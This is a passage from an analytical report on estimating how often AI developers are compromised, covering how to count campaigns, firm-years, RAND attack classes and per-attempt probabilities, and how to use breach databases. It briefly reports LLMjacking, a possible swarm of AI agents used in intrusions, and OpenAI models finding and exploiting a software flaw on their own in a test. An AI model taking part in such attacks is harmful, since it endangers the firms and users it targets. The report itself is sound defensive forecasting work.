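Campaigns also affect how much a forecaster can learn from a record of compromises. If ten firms suffer eight compromises over four years, the estimated rate is 8/40, or 0.2 per firm-year. If the eight compromises were independent, the usual 95% range would run from about 0.09 to 0.39.

If two campaigns caused all eight, the forecaster has seen only two events in four years. The 95% range for the campaign rate is then about 0.06 to 1.8 a year. Multiplying by 4/10 gives a range of 0.02 to 0.72 per firm-year, and even that assumes the next campaign will also hit four firms. The best guess is unchanged, but the top of the range is now 30 times the bottom, up from less than five times. Anyone who publishes a rate per firm-year should therefore say how many separate campaigns it is based on.

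### When to merge intrusions into one campaign

Security teams exchange information about attackers in a standard format called STIX. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025) defines a campaign as a set of malicious activities or attacks that occur over a period of time against a specific set of targets, and adds that campaigns usually have well-defined objectives. In its example, a crime syndicate attacks the executives of one bank during the summer of 2016 to learn about a merger. The standard uses the broader term "intrusion set" for all activity believed to come from a single organisation, which can run many campaigns over a very long period for different purposes.

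Under that definition, a forecaster should count intrusions as one campaign if they share an actor, an objective and a time period, even if the attackers got in by different methods. For example, the SolarWinds hackers' victims belong to one campaign, although about 30% of them had no direct link to SolarWinds.

Intrusions by different actors belong to different campaigns, even if they exploited the same product. In February 2021, Reuters reported that suspected Chinese hackers had also used a flaw in SolarWinds' software to get into US government computers. If that is right, the same product was exploited in at least two campaigns.

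A new objective also starts a new campaign. A state that steals a developer's weights one year and tampers with its training data the next has run two campaigns, although both belong to the same intrusion set.

The definition doesn't limit how long a campaign can be inactive. Six months without known activity seems a reasonable cutoff, after which any new activity counts as a separate campaign. This will sometimes split one operation in two, because a patient spy could easily wait longer. Choosing the cutoff before looking at the incidents matters more than its exact length.

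The hardest part of counting campaigns is usually knowing whether the same actor was behind different intrusions. Companies that track hackers give them their own names, and MITRE lists UNC2452, NOBELIUM, Dark Halo and SolarStorm among the labels that early reports used for the SolarWinds intruders, so someone counting from headlines could have found four actors. The groupings also change. The security company FireEye first tracked the intruders as a new group, UNC2452, then merged it into an older one, APT29, in May 2022, according to an update to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. The merger put the hack in the same intrusion set as APT29's earlier operations, but didn't make them all one campaign. If two recent break-ins at AI developers were similarly linked to one actor, however, two campaigns could become one,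 so a tally should record the date of the attributions it relies on.

If nobody knows who the intruders were, a forecaster can give two totals, one that merges the doubtful cases and one that doesn't.

### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 are a good test of these rules. They count as two intrusions if Fireworks shut the intruders out between October 6 and October 24. The public accounts don't establish whether it did, but the second breach began with a separate attack on a cloud provider, which suggests the intruders needed a new way in.

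Whether the two intrusions form one campaign depends on who was behind them. Yang describes one gang attacking in two phases, while Claims Journal reports that Fireworks named nobody for the later breach. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, writes that Fireworks connects the October 24 attack to a financially motivated group that resells stolen access to language models. The breaches hit the same victim 18 days apart, and two of the three accounts point to the same kind of criminal. One campaign is more likely, so a careful tally would list "one, possibly two".

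The accounts also disagree about which breach exposed customers' unfinished models. Claims Journal attributes the exposure to the early October breach, and Cornelißen attributes it to the later one. A forecaster who counts campaigns can ignore the disagreement if they treat the two breaches as one campaign. A forecaster who counts intrusions has to record whether each breach reached model files, and for now should enter "disputed" for both.

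Uber, Cursor and Notion also each traced an incident to Fireworks, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that the company had built for Fireworks. At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, a key that the company had issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records from its coding agents. Login details in those records let someone tamper with a software extension that Cursor distributes. Uber and Cursor each suffered a foothold, because an intruder got into their own systems.

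Notion makes software for notes and documents. Intruders got transcripts of its customers' chats with an AI assistant from the machines of its supplier, Fireworks. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) states that "this was not a breach of our systems". Notion counts as compromised only if the definition includes private data held by suppliers.

In October 2026, Fireworks had two intrusions, which will both fall within one firm-year. The attackers probably ran one campaign and gained a foothold in at least four firms (Fireworks, its cloud provider, Uber and Cursor). A fifth firm, Notion, lost data. Counting every breach notice as a separate attack would greatly overstate how active the attackers were.

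Notion's case also shows why K is hard to guess in advance. Cornelißen reports that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep none of Notion's data, and that Notion learned only during the investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Before then, a list of suppliers known to hold Notion's data would have left Fireworks out.

### Twelve platforms in one autumn

*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a blog post for the security company Wiz, reports that at least nine companies that provide tools and computing to AI developers disclosed incidents in October 2026. Read and McCarthy added three more companies in early November, for a total of twelve. The incidents could be one campaign or as many as twelve.

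Wiz tracks the incidents as an "overall campaign", and some evidence supports this. One victim, Andromeda, called its incident part of an industry-wide attack, and three other victims reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents. All the public reports describe intruders searching for stored keys, especially keys to AI services. Criminals use such keys to run language models at someone else's expense, a practice the industry calls LLMjacking.

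But Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier that linked the attacks. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, OpenCode blamed an old system, and Warp suspected a third-party vendor. Greig quotes Google's investigators, who attribute LLMjacking to a "diverse set" of criminal groups in several regions. Some of these groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it. Unrelated thieves who all want to sell AI access would behave in much the same way.

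Wiz found strong evidence that a single actor misused keys belonging to two organisations. The first unauthorised use of both keys came in the same one-minute sweep, within half an hour of the reported theft, and for days afterwards the calls on the two keys ran about a minute apart. That is good reason to count the misuse of the two keys together. However, both keys appear to have come from the breach of one platform, so the evidence does little to connect the twelve platforms. The person testing the keys also may not have been the one who stole them.

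The average firm's rate of compromise doesn't depend on how incidents are grouped into campaigns. If a year's only incidents among N firms were one campaign that hit twelve firms, or twelve campaigns that each hit one, the rate is 12/N per firm-year either way. The grouping does matter to a government estimating the chance of at least one campaign next year, which is 63% at a rate of one campaign a year and practically 100% at twelve.

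The rate per firm-year has a different problem because it depends on the number of AI developer platforms, and nobody has a fixed list of them. The rate is 0.12 if there are 100 platforms and 0.012 if there are 1,000. Blog posts and news stories about a wave of attacks usually list only the victims, so we can use them to count campaigns or compromises, but not the firm-years to divide by.

### New intrusions and years spent compromised

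An intruder who gets in during November and stays until March has compromised the firm in two calendar years. A forecaster can count this as one new intrusion or two compromised years, and a rate based on either count is sometimes called the "annual rate of compromise".

SolarWinds, for example, found that the intruders had been inside its systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, so since about January 2019 or earlier. If they kept their access until the hack came to light in December 2020, the case counts as one new intrusion in 2019 or earlier and none in 2020, but as at least two compromised firm-years.

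The difference grows with the length of the stay. Suppose intrusions start at a rate of 0.2 per firm-year and last d years each. The annual probabilities are

new intrusion during the year = 1 − exp(−0.2)

intruder inside at some point in the year = 1 − exp(−0.2 × (1 + d))

The formula uses 1 + d because an intrusion that began up to d years before January still overlaps with the year. If each stay lasts 14 months, the chance of a new intrusion during the year is 18%, but the chance that an intruder is inside at some point in the year is 35%. On any given day, the chance is 1 − exp(−0.2 × d), or 21%. If each stay lasts two weeks, the annual chances are 18% and 19%, and the chance on a given day is under 1%.

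Counting new intrusions is the better way to judge how well a firm keeps people out, but the chance that somebody is already inside is more useful to a developer about to start a secret training run. Time when a firm has an intruder inside should still count toward firm-years, because a different intruder can break in while the first is there.

The definition also needs a rule for repeat intrusions by the same attackers. GuidePoint Security's *Analysis of the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* describes an organisation that the same hackers broke into three times, the last time through SolarWinds in July 2020. The organisation found and removed them between intrusions, so they had to get in again each time, which makes these three separate intrusions. All three had similar objectives, including access to the organisation's email system, so they could still belong to one campaign if the gaps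 between them were short enough.

A victim can wrongly believe it has removed an intruder. If investigators later discover that the intruder kept a hidden way in throughout, the three intrusions become one long one, which lowers the count of new intrusions and raises the time spent compromised.

### Firms that enter, close or merge

A firm should contribute firm-years only for the time it was under observation. A developer that joins the list on July 1 contributes half a firm-year by the end of December, and only its compromises after that date count.

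A breach rate per firm-year should include firms that have since closed. Zeabur, one of the platforms on Wiz's list, is shutting down because of its breach. Suppose 20 platforms operate for a full year, intruders break into five, and two of those five close at the end of December. The rate is 5/20, or 0.25 breaches per firm-year. A forecaster who lists only the platforms still in business in January will count 18 firms and three breaches, a rate of 0.17. The worst breaches are the most likely to put a firm out of business, so leaving out closed firms understates the rate most when breaches have been severe.

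Mergers have the opposite effect and raise the rate. Ten firms with 0.2 compromises each per year suffer two a year in total. If they merge in pairs and attackers carry on as before, there are still two compromises a year but only five firm-years, so the rate doubles to 0.4 even though no firm has become less secure. Analysts can avoid this by counting the two halves of a merged firm separately while they have separate networks and accounts. Once an intruder in one half can easily reach the other, the halves are one target and should count as one firm.

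It helps to date a compromise by when the intruder got in. If a company acquires another and then discovers an intruder who broke into the acquired company before the purchase, the compromise belongs to the acquired company's record, even though the buyer will have to announce it.

### Why an average firm may not exist

Counting firm-years gives a start-up with 50 staff the same weight as a company with 50,000. This is a problem for Wiz's list, which includes small start-ups alongside Brev, a platform owned by the chipmaker Nvidia. Brev could be counted as a small firm in its own right, but if Nvidia is counted instead, one of the world's largest companies gets the same weight as a small start-up such as Zeabur.

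Attackers don't choose their victims evenly either. In the ten-firm example, suppose every campaign goes after the same four developers because they have the best models. Each of the four then faces a rate of 0.5 per firm-year, or a 39% chance of compromise in a year, and the other six face none. The average rate is still 0.2, but the corresponding 18% annual probability is wrong for all ten firms. For a single firm, the K/N in the formula should be the share of campaigns that hit that firm.

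The same caution applies to the 0.3% for SolarWinds. Neuberger said that several of the agencies were of high interest to foreign intelligence and that many of the companies were technology firms, including some whose products could help the hackers break into others. A frontier developer that used Orion would have been much more like those victims than like the average customer, so its chance of being among the 100 was probably far above 0.3%. Estimating that chance would require knowing how many similar companies had installed the update and escaped.

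The easiest remedy is to estimate one rate for the few developers with the strongest models and another for the rest, although each group then has fewer events. Another option is to change the unit of exposure. If most break-ins start with a stolen staff password, compromises per 1,000 employees per year may be more comparable across firms than compromises per firm. For theft of weights, the number of places where a developer stores full copies might be a better measure of exposure, but developers rarely publish that number.

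## Reading figures stated per attempt

Some influential figures on AI security give the chance that a single attack succeeds, or a yearly total built from that chance, rather than a rate per firm-year or per campaign. Treating the chance for a single attack as a yearly risk can badly overstate or understate the risk, because there may be many attacks in a year or none. The sources also differ in how they define an attempt, its target and success.

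### RAND's classes of attack operation

This table shows the resources behind each of RAND's five classes of operational capacity.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
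| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that leading states rank highest |

An insider has much less money and skill than ten professional hackers, but much more access. RAND puts both in the same class because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment.

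The classes describe operations, not attackers. A skilled hacker who sends the same crude phishing message to thousands of firms is running an OC1 operation, and a state's routine spying is usually OC4. A forecaster who assigned every state intrusion to OC5 would greatly overstate the resources behind most of them.

### What a score of 5 means

RAND lists 38 methods that could help someone steal model weights and scores each method for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

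| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the OC5 column of the RAND study, 20 of the 38 methods score 5. According to the study's boxed note on how to interpret the scores, this does not mean that a leading state has a better than 80% chance of stealing a frontier model this year.

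Each score covers one operation rather than a year of operations, and RAND warns that the overall chance of success is higher if many attempts are likely. This matters most for the low scores. When RAND matches defences to attackers, it treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but a method that works one time in ten also scores 1. Over 20 independent attempts, that method would have an 88% chance of working at least once.

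The target is an average technology company with only the security measures that are available everywhere. This corresponds to the lowest of RAND's five security levels, which RAND considers too weak to reliably stop any but the most trivial attackers. A frontier developer with a large security team should be harder to attack. When a method targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score is instead for a company that has that defence, so two scores in the same column can describe differently protected companies.

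An attempt succeeds if the method directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights. An attacker who bribes an engineer for a useful login has succeeded, even if the theft later fails. Running code on a random laptop with no useful permissions would count as a foothold but not as a success. The scores therefore don't measure the chance of a foothold, research-network access or weight theft.

The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to use a method if stealing the weights required it. A military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, presumably because few states would accept the consequences, not because an AI company could hold off an army. But the scores don't measure how often anyone tries to steal weights.

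RAND is less clear about which attacker it means. A note under the scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the class, while the boxed note refers to the member of the class who is best at the method. The boxed note is probably the better guide, because RAND gave the experts the definitions in it. If so, the OC3 score for one method might describe a criminal gang and the score for another a senior researcher, and there may be no single OC3 attacker who matches every score in the column.

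### Why the scores can't be multiplied into a chance of theft

Real attacks usually combine several methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the entries in such lists as "individual techniques, not complete operations". A forecaster might therefore pick four methods that each have an 80% chance of success, multiply the probabilities, and get a 41% chance of theft.

The result of that calculation could be too low. A RAND score already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks the method depends on, so multiplying scores can count the same difficulty twice. The calculation also ignores attackers who switch methods when one fails. An attacker with two independent methods, each with a 50% chance of working, has a 75% chance that at least one works. The result could also be too high, because a frontier developer is better protected than RAND's average company.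 The scores are useful for deciding which methods a developer should defend against, but they aren't enough to calculate the chance of theft.

### Judgements from 2024

RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each score is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of their opinions, not a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about supply chains, physical intrusion and human spying. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores that matter most for theft by a state are among those with the least agreement.

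RAND scored what was feasible at the time and marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five methods specific to AI. Finding unknown software flaws was not one of the seven, and RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for it. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models found and used such a flaw on their own during a test. An amateur with a similar model might now deserve a higher score. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so it is less clear how the odds have changed for a well-run developer.

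The 2026 follow-up on algorithmic insights also uses scores from 1 to 5, but they have a different meaning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate each method as feasible or not, then converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A 5 therefore suggests that experts widely agreed a method was feasible, not necessarily that it works more than 80% of the time.

### The security levels in AI 2027

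In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI development scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) puts numbers on RAND's security levels. RAND defines level 4 as a system that "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while Dean defines it as a 95% chance of defeating an OC4 attempt to steal frontier model weights in under two months. Dean's definitions of the other four levels have the same form, each with its own class of attacker.

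This is closer to what a forecaster needs, because the target is a frontier developer and success means stealing the weights. But a level describes what a defence can withstand, not how likely a theft is. If a developer is at level 2 and no higher, an OC2 attempt has at most a 5% chance of success and an OC3 attempt has more than 5%, which could mean 6% or 90%. Dean judged in April 2025 that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2, on the assumption that about 1,000 employees at these companies worked with the weights, and that Google might be at level 3. Those ratings say almost nothing about how often a leading state would succeed. (Dean also reports a poll on whether a state will steal a leading American model before 2030, but that is a separate forecast.)

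The two-month limit is also hard to apply. RAND defines an OC4 operation as lasting a year and an OC5 operation as lasting longer. Dean links the limit to how fast the thief must send the data out, so it may cover only the copying. If it covers the whole attempt, a thief who successfully stole the weights in three months wouldn't count against the developer's level.

Dean labels these levels WSL1 to WSL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same labels for RAND's original levels, which have no percentage or time limit. A claim that a developer has reached "WSL3" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which definition applies.

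### From one attempt to a year

Suppose each attempt has a chance q of success, and a developer faces n attempts in a year. The chance that any one attempt fails is 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − q multiplied by itself n times, so

annual probability = 1 − (1 − q)^n

A developer that only just meets one of Dean's levels stops 95% of attempts by that class of attacker, so q is 5%. At five independent attempts a year, the annual probability of theft is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. At ten attempts a year it is about 40%, and the developer is more likely than not to lose its weights within two years.

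If the number of attempts varies randomly around an average of m a year, thefts average m × q a year, and the annual probability is 1 − exp(−m × q). With an average of five attempts, that gives 22%, almost the same as before.

Each class of attacker needs its own value of q. In an invented example, a developer faces 40 OC2 attempts a year with a 0.1% chance of succeeding each, three OC3 attempts with a 2% chance each, and one OC4 attempt with a 15% chance. The chance that all 44 fail is 0.999^40 × 0.98^3 × 0.85, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of theft. Most of that comes from the OC4 attempt. A single count of attempts wouldn't show this, because 40 of the 44 are OC2.

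### A definition that covers two years

A participant in one online forum discussion defined security against states differently, as an 80–90% chance that even a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights over two years. The participant thought this roughly matched RAND's level 5.

A failure rate of 80–90% is a weaker standard than Dean's 95% if the state makes only one attempt, because the chance of theft is then 10–20% rather than 5%. But if the state makes a new attempt every two months, it gets 12 attempts in two years. At Dean's 5% per attempt, the chance of theft reaches 46%, assuming the attempts are independent. To meet the forum definition, the developer would have to keep the chance of success per attempt to between 0.9% and 1.8%. Which standard is stricter depends on the number of attempts, which neither definition states.

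The forum definition is easier to turn into a yearly risk because it already covers a fixed period. If the risk is constant, 10–20% over two years is about 5–11% a year. That covers only one country's effort, so a forecaster would have to add the risk from everyone else.

The participants also understood "top priority" differently. The first meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year, but the second took it to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities, alongside the state's survival. Even after the first clarified the meaning, the second didn't think it reasonable to expect two years of protection for a file that was in use.

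### When attempts meet the same defence

Attempts on one developer are not independent, because they all face many of the same locks, software and staff. Several attackers may find the same serious flaw in the system that guards the weights, or they may all fail if it has none.

The 5% in Dean's definition could mean either of two things. Each attempt might have an independent 5% chance of succeeding, in which case more attempts mean more risk. Or a forecaster might be 95% sure that the defence stops every attempt of that class and see a 5% chance that it stops none, in which case ten attempts are no more dangerous than one.

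However the attempts are related, the annual probability is at least q and at most n × q (or 100%, if that is smaller). It equals q if the attempts all succeed or fail together, and it reaches n × q only if no two attempts would ever succeed in the same year.

This table uses a q of 5% throughout. In the "partly shared" column, there is an 80% chance that the defence is sound, in which case each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a 20% chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case each attempt has a 21% chance. The average chance per attempt is still 5%.

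| Attempts per year | All succeed or fail together | Partly shared | Independent | No two succeed in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% | 64% | 100% |

If the average q is right, doubt about the quality of the defence makes the annual probability lower than the independent figure, so the independent formula is a reasonable choice for someone who would rather overestimate the risk. It works less well over several years, because a developer that has survived 20 attempts is more likely to have the sound defence. Its risk next year should therefore be lower than the table's figure for a developer with no record.

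Attempts can also affect each other directly. An attacker may learn from an earlier failed attempt where the monitoring is weak, or the developer may notice the attempt and fix the weakness. A forecaster who expects either should give each attempt its own q. If three successive attempts have chances of 2%, 5% and 10%, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 16%.

### SaferAI's four factors

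The AI safety organisation SaferAI led a project that treats the number of attempts as a quantity to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks to see how AI might change the damage they cause. Each model has the form

expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

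Leaving out the last factor gives the expected number of successful attacks per year. For example, if 20 groups each make five attempts a year and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the expected number is two a year across all targets. If those targets are 40 similar firms, the rate is 0.05 per firm per year.

None of the nine models covers the theft of AI model weights. They range from phishing by amateurs to sabotage of infrastructure, and the closest is OC5 espionage against targets such as governments and defence companies. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so a forecaster should use only the models' structure.

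Anyone who uses a per-attempt figure has to define an attempt the same way for both the number of attempts and the chance of success. In some of the models, an attacker who fails during preparation never makes an attempt, so the failure lowers the number of attempts rather than the chance of success. In phishing, an attempt could mean a single email or a whole campaign of thousands. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails and each has an independent 0.1% chance of working, the campaign has a 63% chance of at least one success. Applying the 63% to each email would make success look virtually certain, and applying the 0.1% to the whole campaign would make it look almost impossible.

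Murray and colleagues also ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts worked on only one of the nine models, in which OC3 criminals attack small companies with ransomware. For the other eight models, language models simulated the experts.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities. The language models' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

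This is only modest evidence that forecasters know less about the number of attempts than about the chance of success. The experts were estimating how much AI would change each factor, not how many attacks happen now. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit, so some of the difference may come from the scale. They also found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total damage.

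### How many attempts there are

The stronger reason to distrust an estimate of the number of attempts is that outsiders have almost nothing to base it on. Attackers don't publish how often they try, and victims miss some attempts. A forecaster estimating the chance of success can at least start from expert judgements like RAND's and the results of authorised tests, although Murray and colleagues say good data on that is rare too.

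The public figures cover operations against every kind of target. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. It also cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but doesn't say how many would qualify as OC4. Dean restates RAND's estimate of capability as a count of actual operations, with more than 100 "executed per year globally".

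Suppose states run 100 OC4 operations a year, five developers are equally attractive targets, and each attempt to steal their weights has a 5% chance of success. If 1% of the operations target frontier weights, each developer faces an average of 0.2 attempts a year and about a 1% annual probability of theft. If 20% do, each faces an average of four attempts and an 18% probability. If states run 300 operations and 20% target weights, each developer faces an average of 12 attempts and a 45% probability. All three probabilities assume independent attempts and equally good defences, and the public record doesn't show which is closest to the true risk.

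A developer's security team can estimate the number of serious attempts somewhat better, because it can count the ones it detects. If it detected three last year and thinks it detects half of them, its best guess is six. That detection rate is also a guess, and it is probably too high for the most capable attackers, who take the most care to avoid being noticed.

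## Borrowing counts and converting between stages

So few compromises of frontier developers are publicly known that most estimates of their risk start from someone else's count, usually of break-ins at ordinary companies or of operations by states. Before using such a count, a forecaster has to find out what it includes and convert it to the stage the estimate covers.

### What Verizon counts

The best-known source on ordinary companies is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecoms company, compiles it from the cases of almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The report covers 31,861 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, of which 22,625 were breaches. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which data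 are confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, so possible exposure isn't enough.

Neither number is a count of footholds. The incidents include 5,514 denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic until it stops working and don't require the attacker to get inside. The breach count leaves out intruders who took nothing, but it includes many accidents. Insiders played a part in 12% of breaches, often by making a mistake or emailing work files home. Third parties were involved in 48%, which partly overlaps with the insider cases, and in some of these third-party breaches the intruder entered only the systems of a supplier that held the organisation's data.

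Verizon records its cases in VERIS, a standard vocabulary for describing incidents. Each VERIS record allows one primary victim. *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* (Spitler, 2017) gives the example of thieves who infect a dental office's computer, capture its banking password and wire $51,201 to Romania. Researchers would enter this as two linked records, one for the dentist and one for the bank. VERIS also has an optional field for linking incidents that belong to one campaign, but the headline totals are closer to a count of firms than of campaigns, so one campaign against 100 companies could add 100 breaches.

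VERIS can also record failed attacks. According to *Incident Tracking and Reporting*, a guide on a California government website that reproduces the VERIS instructions, users can record a near miss by filling in the attacker, method and target and leaving the harm blank. Verizon leaves near misses out of its report. It includes only confirmed incidents and usually requires at least seven details about each.

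### What the lists of state operations count

The *Cyber Operations Tracker*, run by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists publicly known operations since 2005 in which researchers suspect the perpetrators worked with a state. It includes espionage and sabotage, but also denial-of-service attacks and website defacement. Some entries describe a single incident and others a hacking group, so counting entries doesn't give the number of attacks. The timeline appears to stop at 2023.

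A case can enter that tracker long after it happened. In 2015 hackers calling themselves the Cyber Caliphate attacked the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, and people first took them for terrorists. News that French intelligence suspected Russia emerged only months later.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a research project led by the University of Heidelberg. Its *Methodology* requires each case to involve a publicly reported violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The case must also have a political dimension, such as a state attacker or a government victim, or involve critical infrastructure, so many ransomware attacks on businesses don't qualify. Under the project's codebook (EuRepoC, 2023), a foiled attack counts only if the attacker had got into the network at some point.

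EuRepoC is the easiest of these sources to sort by stage. Its code for "hijacking without misuse" covers incidents in which an intruder gained a foothold but did nothing obvious with it. Data theft has a separate code. The records also show who attributed the attack and on what basis, from an anonymous remark in the press to an indictment.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, keeps a shorter list. Its *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2025) focuses on state actions, espionage and attacks that cost more than a million dollars. It doesn't state how far an attacker must get for an incident to count. One entry describes an attack on Morocco's social security fund that exposed data on nearly two million people from about 500,000 companies.

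| Source | How far the attacker must get | What one entry represents | Other conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, incident | Any harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability | One victim | Enough detail to classify | A contributor's confirmed case, public or not |
| Verizon, breach | Data reach an unauthorised party | One victim | Same, with exceptions | Confirmed disclosure |
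| Council on Foreign Relations | No single test | An incident or a hacking group | Suspected state sponsor | Public reports |
| EuRepoC | Same three harms; foiled attacks need entry to the network | One incident, with any number of victims | Political dimension or critical infrastructure | Public reports, with the basis for blame recorded |
| CSIS | No stated test | One incident, with any number of victims | State action, espionage or losses above $1 million | Whatever the editors learn of |

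Adding these lists together would count some attacks twice, because the Council on Foreign Relations took some of its entries from the CSIS list. A case that appears in both also may not have had two independent checks.

### Trying a known case

A quick way to check a source is to ask whether its rules would include an incident whose facts are well known. The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum is a good test because the intruder took valuable secrets but, executives believed, had no link to a government.

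The OpenAI incident meets Verizon's definition of a breach, but it would be in the data only if a contributor knew about it and reported it to Verizon. Verizon's records are anonymous, so an outsider couldn't tell whether it was included. The Council on Foreign Relations would leave it out unless someone came to suspect a state. EuRepoC would include it only if politicians had taken up the case or its coders had treated OpenAI as critical infrastructure. The second is possible, since the codebook's infrastructure categories include digital providers and research.

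Whether the forum breach belongs on CSIS's list depends on the edition. *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2014) focused on successful attacks on government agencies, defence and high-tech companies, along with costly economic crimes, and conceded that "significance is in the eye of the beholder". The breach fits that wording, but it would fit the 2025 wording only if it counted as espionage.

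### When a new rule looks like a trend

Changes of this kind can look like changes in the number of attacks. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, or about 137 a year. In the last quarter of 2025, the project added 207 operations to its database (Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, *Q4 Briefing 2025*, 2026). Multiplying by four gives 828 a year, so someone comparing the two annual figures might conclude that attacks had increased sixfold.

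Part of that increase may be real, but the two figures measure different things. The dataset sorts incidents by when they began, while the briefing counts the incidents the project added, which can include older cases. In early 2023, the project also began to include all attacks on critical infrastructure, and EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing January 2024* (2024) attributes part of the rise since then to that change.

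Counting a different unit can even reverse a trend. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger found slightly fewer operations against targets in the European Union in 2025 than in 2024, but more affected targets. A forecaster who wants a rate per firm should use the number of targets.

### From a count to a rate

None of these sources provides a denominator. Verizon's breaches come from organisations in 145 countries, but nobody knows how many organisations its contributors would have heard about if a breach had occurred. Its percentages don't provide a denominator either, because they are shares of the breaches that succeeded, were noticed and reached Verizon. Ransomware appeared in 48% of those breaches, but as the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix to the report, this doesn't mean that an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware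 attack.

An insurer's records would be a better starting point, because an insurer knows how many firms it covers. Suppose 1,000 insured technology firms make 60 claims for intrusions in a year. That is 0.06 claims per firm-year, but firms claim only when an intrusion costs them more than the excess on their policy. If one foothold in ten leads to a claim, the rate is 0.6 footholds per firm-year. The one in ten is a guess, and if the true fraction is one in 30, the rate is 1.8.

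### The chain from foothold to weight theft

Once a forecaster has a foothold rate, step probabilities convert it into a rate of weight theft:

rate of weight theft = rate of footholds × chance of reaching the research network × chance of theft from there

Suppose a developer suffers two footholds a year, one in ten footholds reaches the research network, and one in ten of those ends in theft. Over 100 firm-years, that makes 200 footholds, 20 cases of research-network access and two thefts. If the events are independent, the annual probability of at least one event at each stage is 1 − exp(−rate), where the rate is the expected number of those events per year.

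| Event | Rate per firm-year | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 2 | 86% |
| Research-network access | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 18% |
| Weight theft | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 2% |

Three forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore publish an 86%, an 18% or a 2% chance of "compromise" this year.

Forecasters have to multiply the step probabilities by the rate, not by the annual probability. Multiplying 86% by 0.1 twice gives 0.9%, less than half the correct figure, because a year with five footholds adds no more to the 86% than a year with one. To convert a published annual probability P to another stage, a forecaster should first turn it back into a rate with −ln(1 − P).

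Each step probability also has to match the rule used to count footholds. Suppose a looser rule includes every time a thief tests a stolen password, which raises the count from two footholds a year to 20. None of the extra 18 reaches the research network, so the chance that a foothold leads there falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the rate of theft stays at 0.02 a year. But a forecaster who took the 20 from one source and the 0.1 from another would get 0.2 thefts a year, or an annual probability of 18% instead of 2%.

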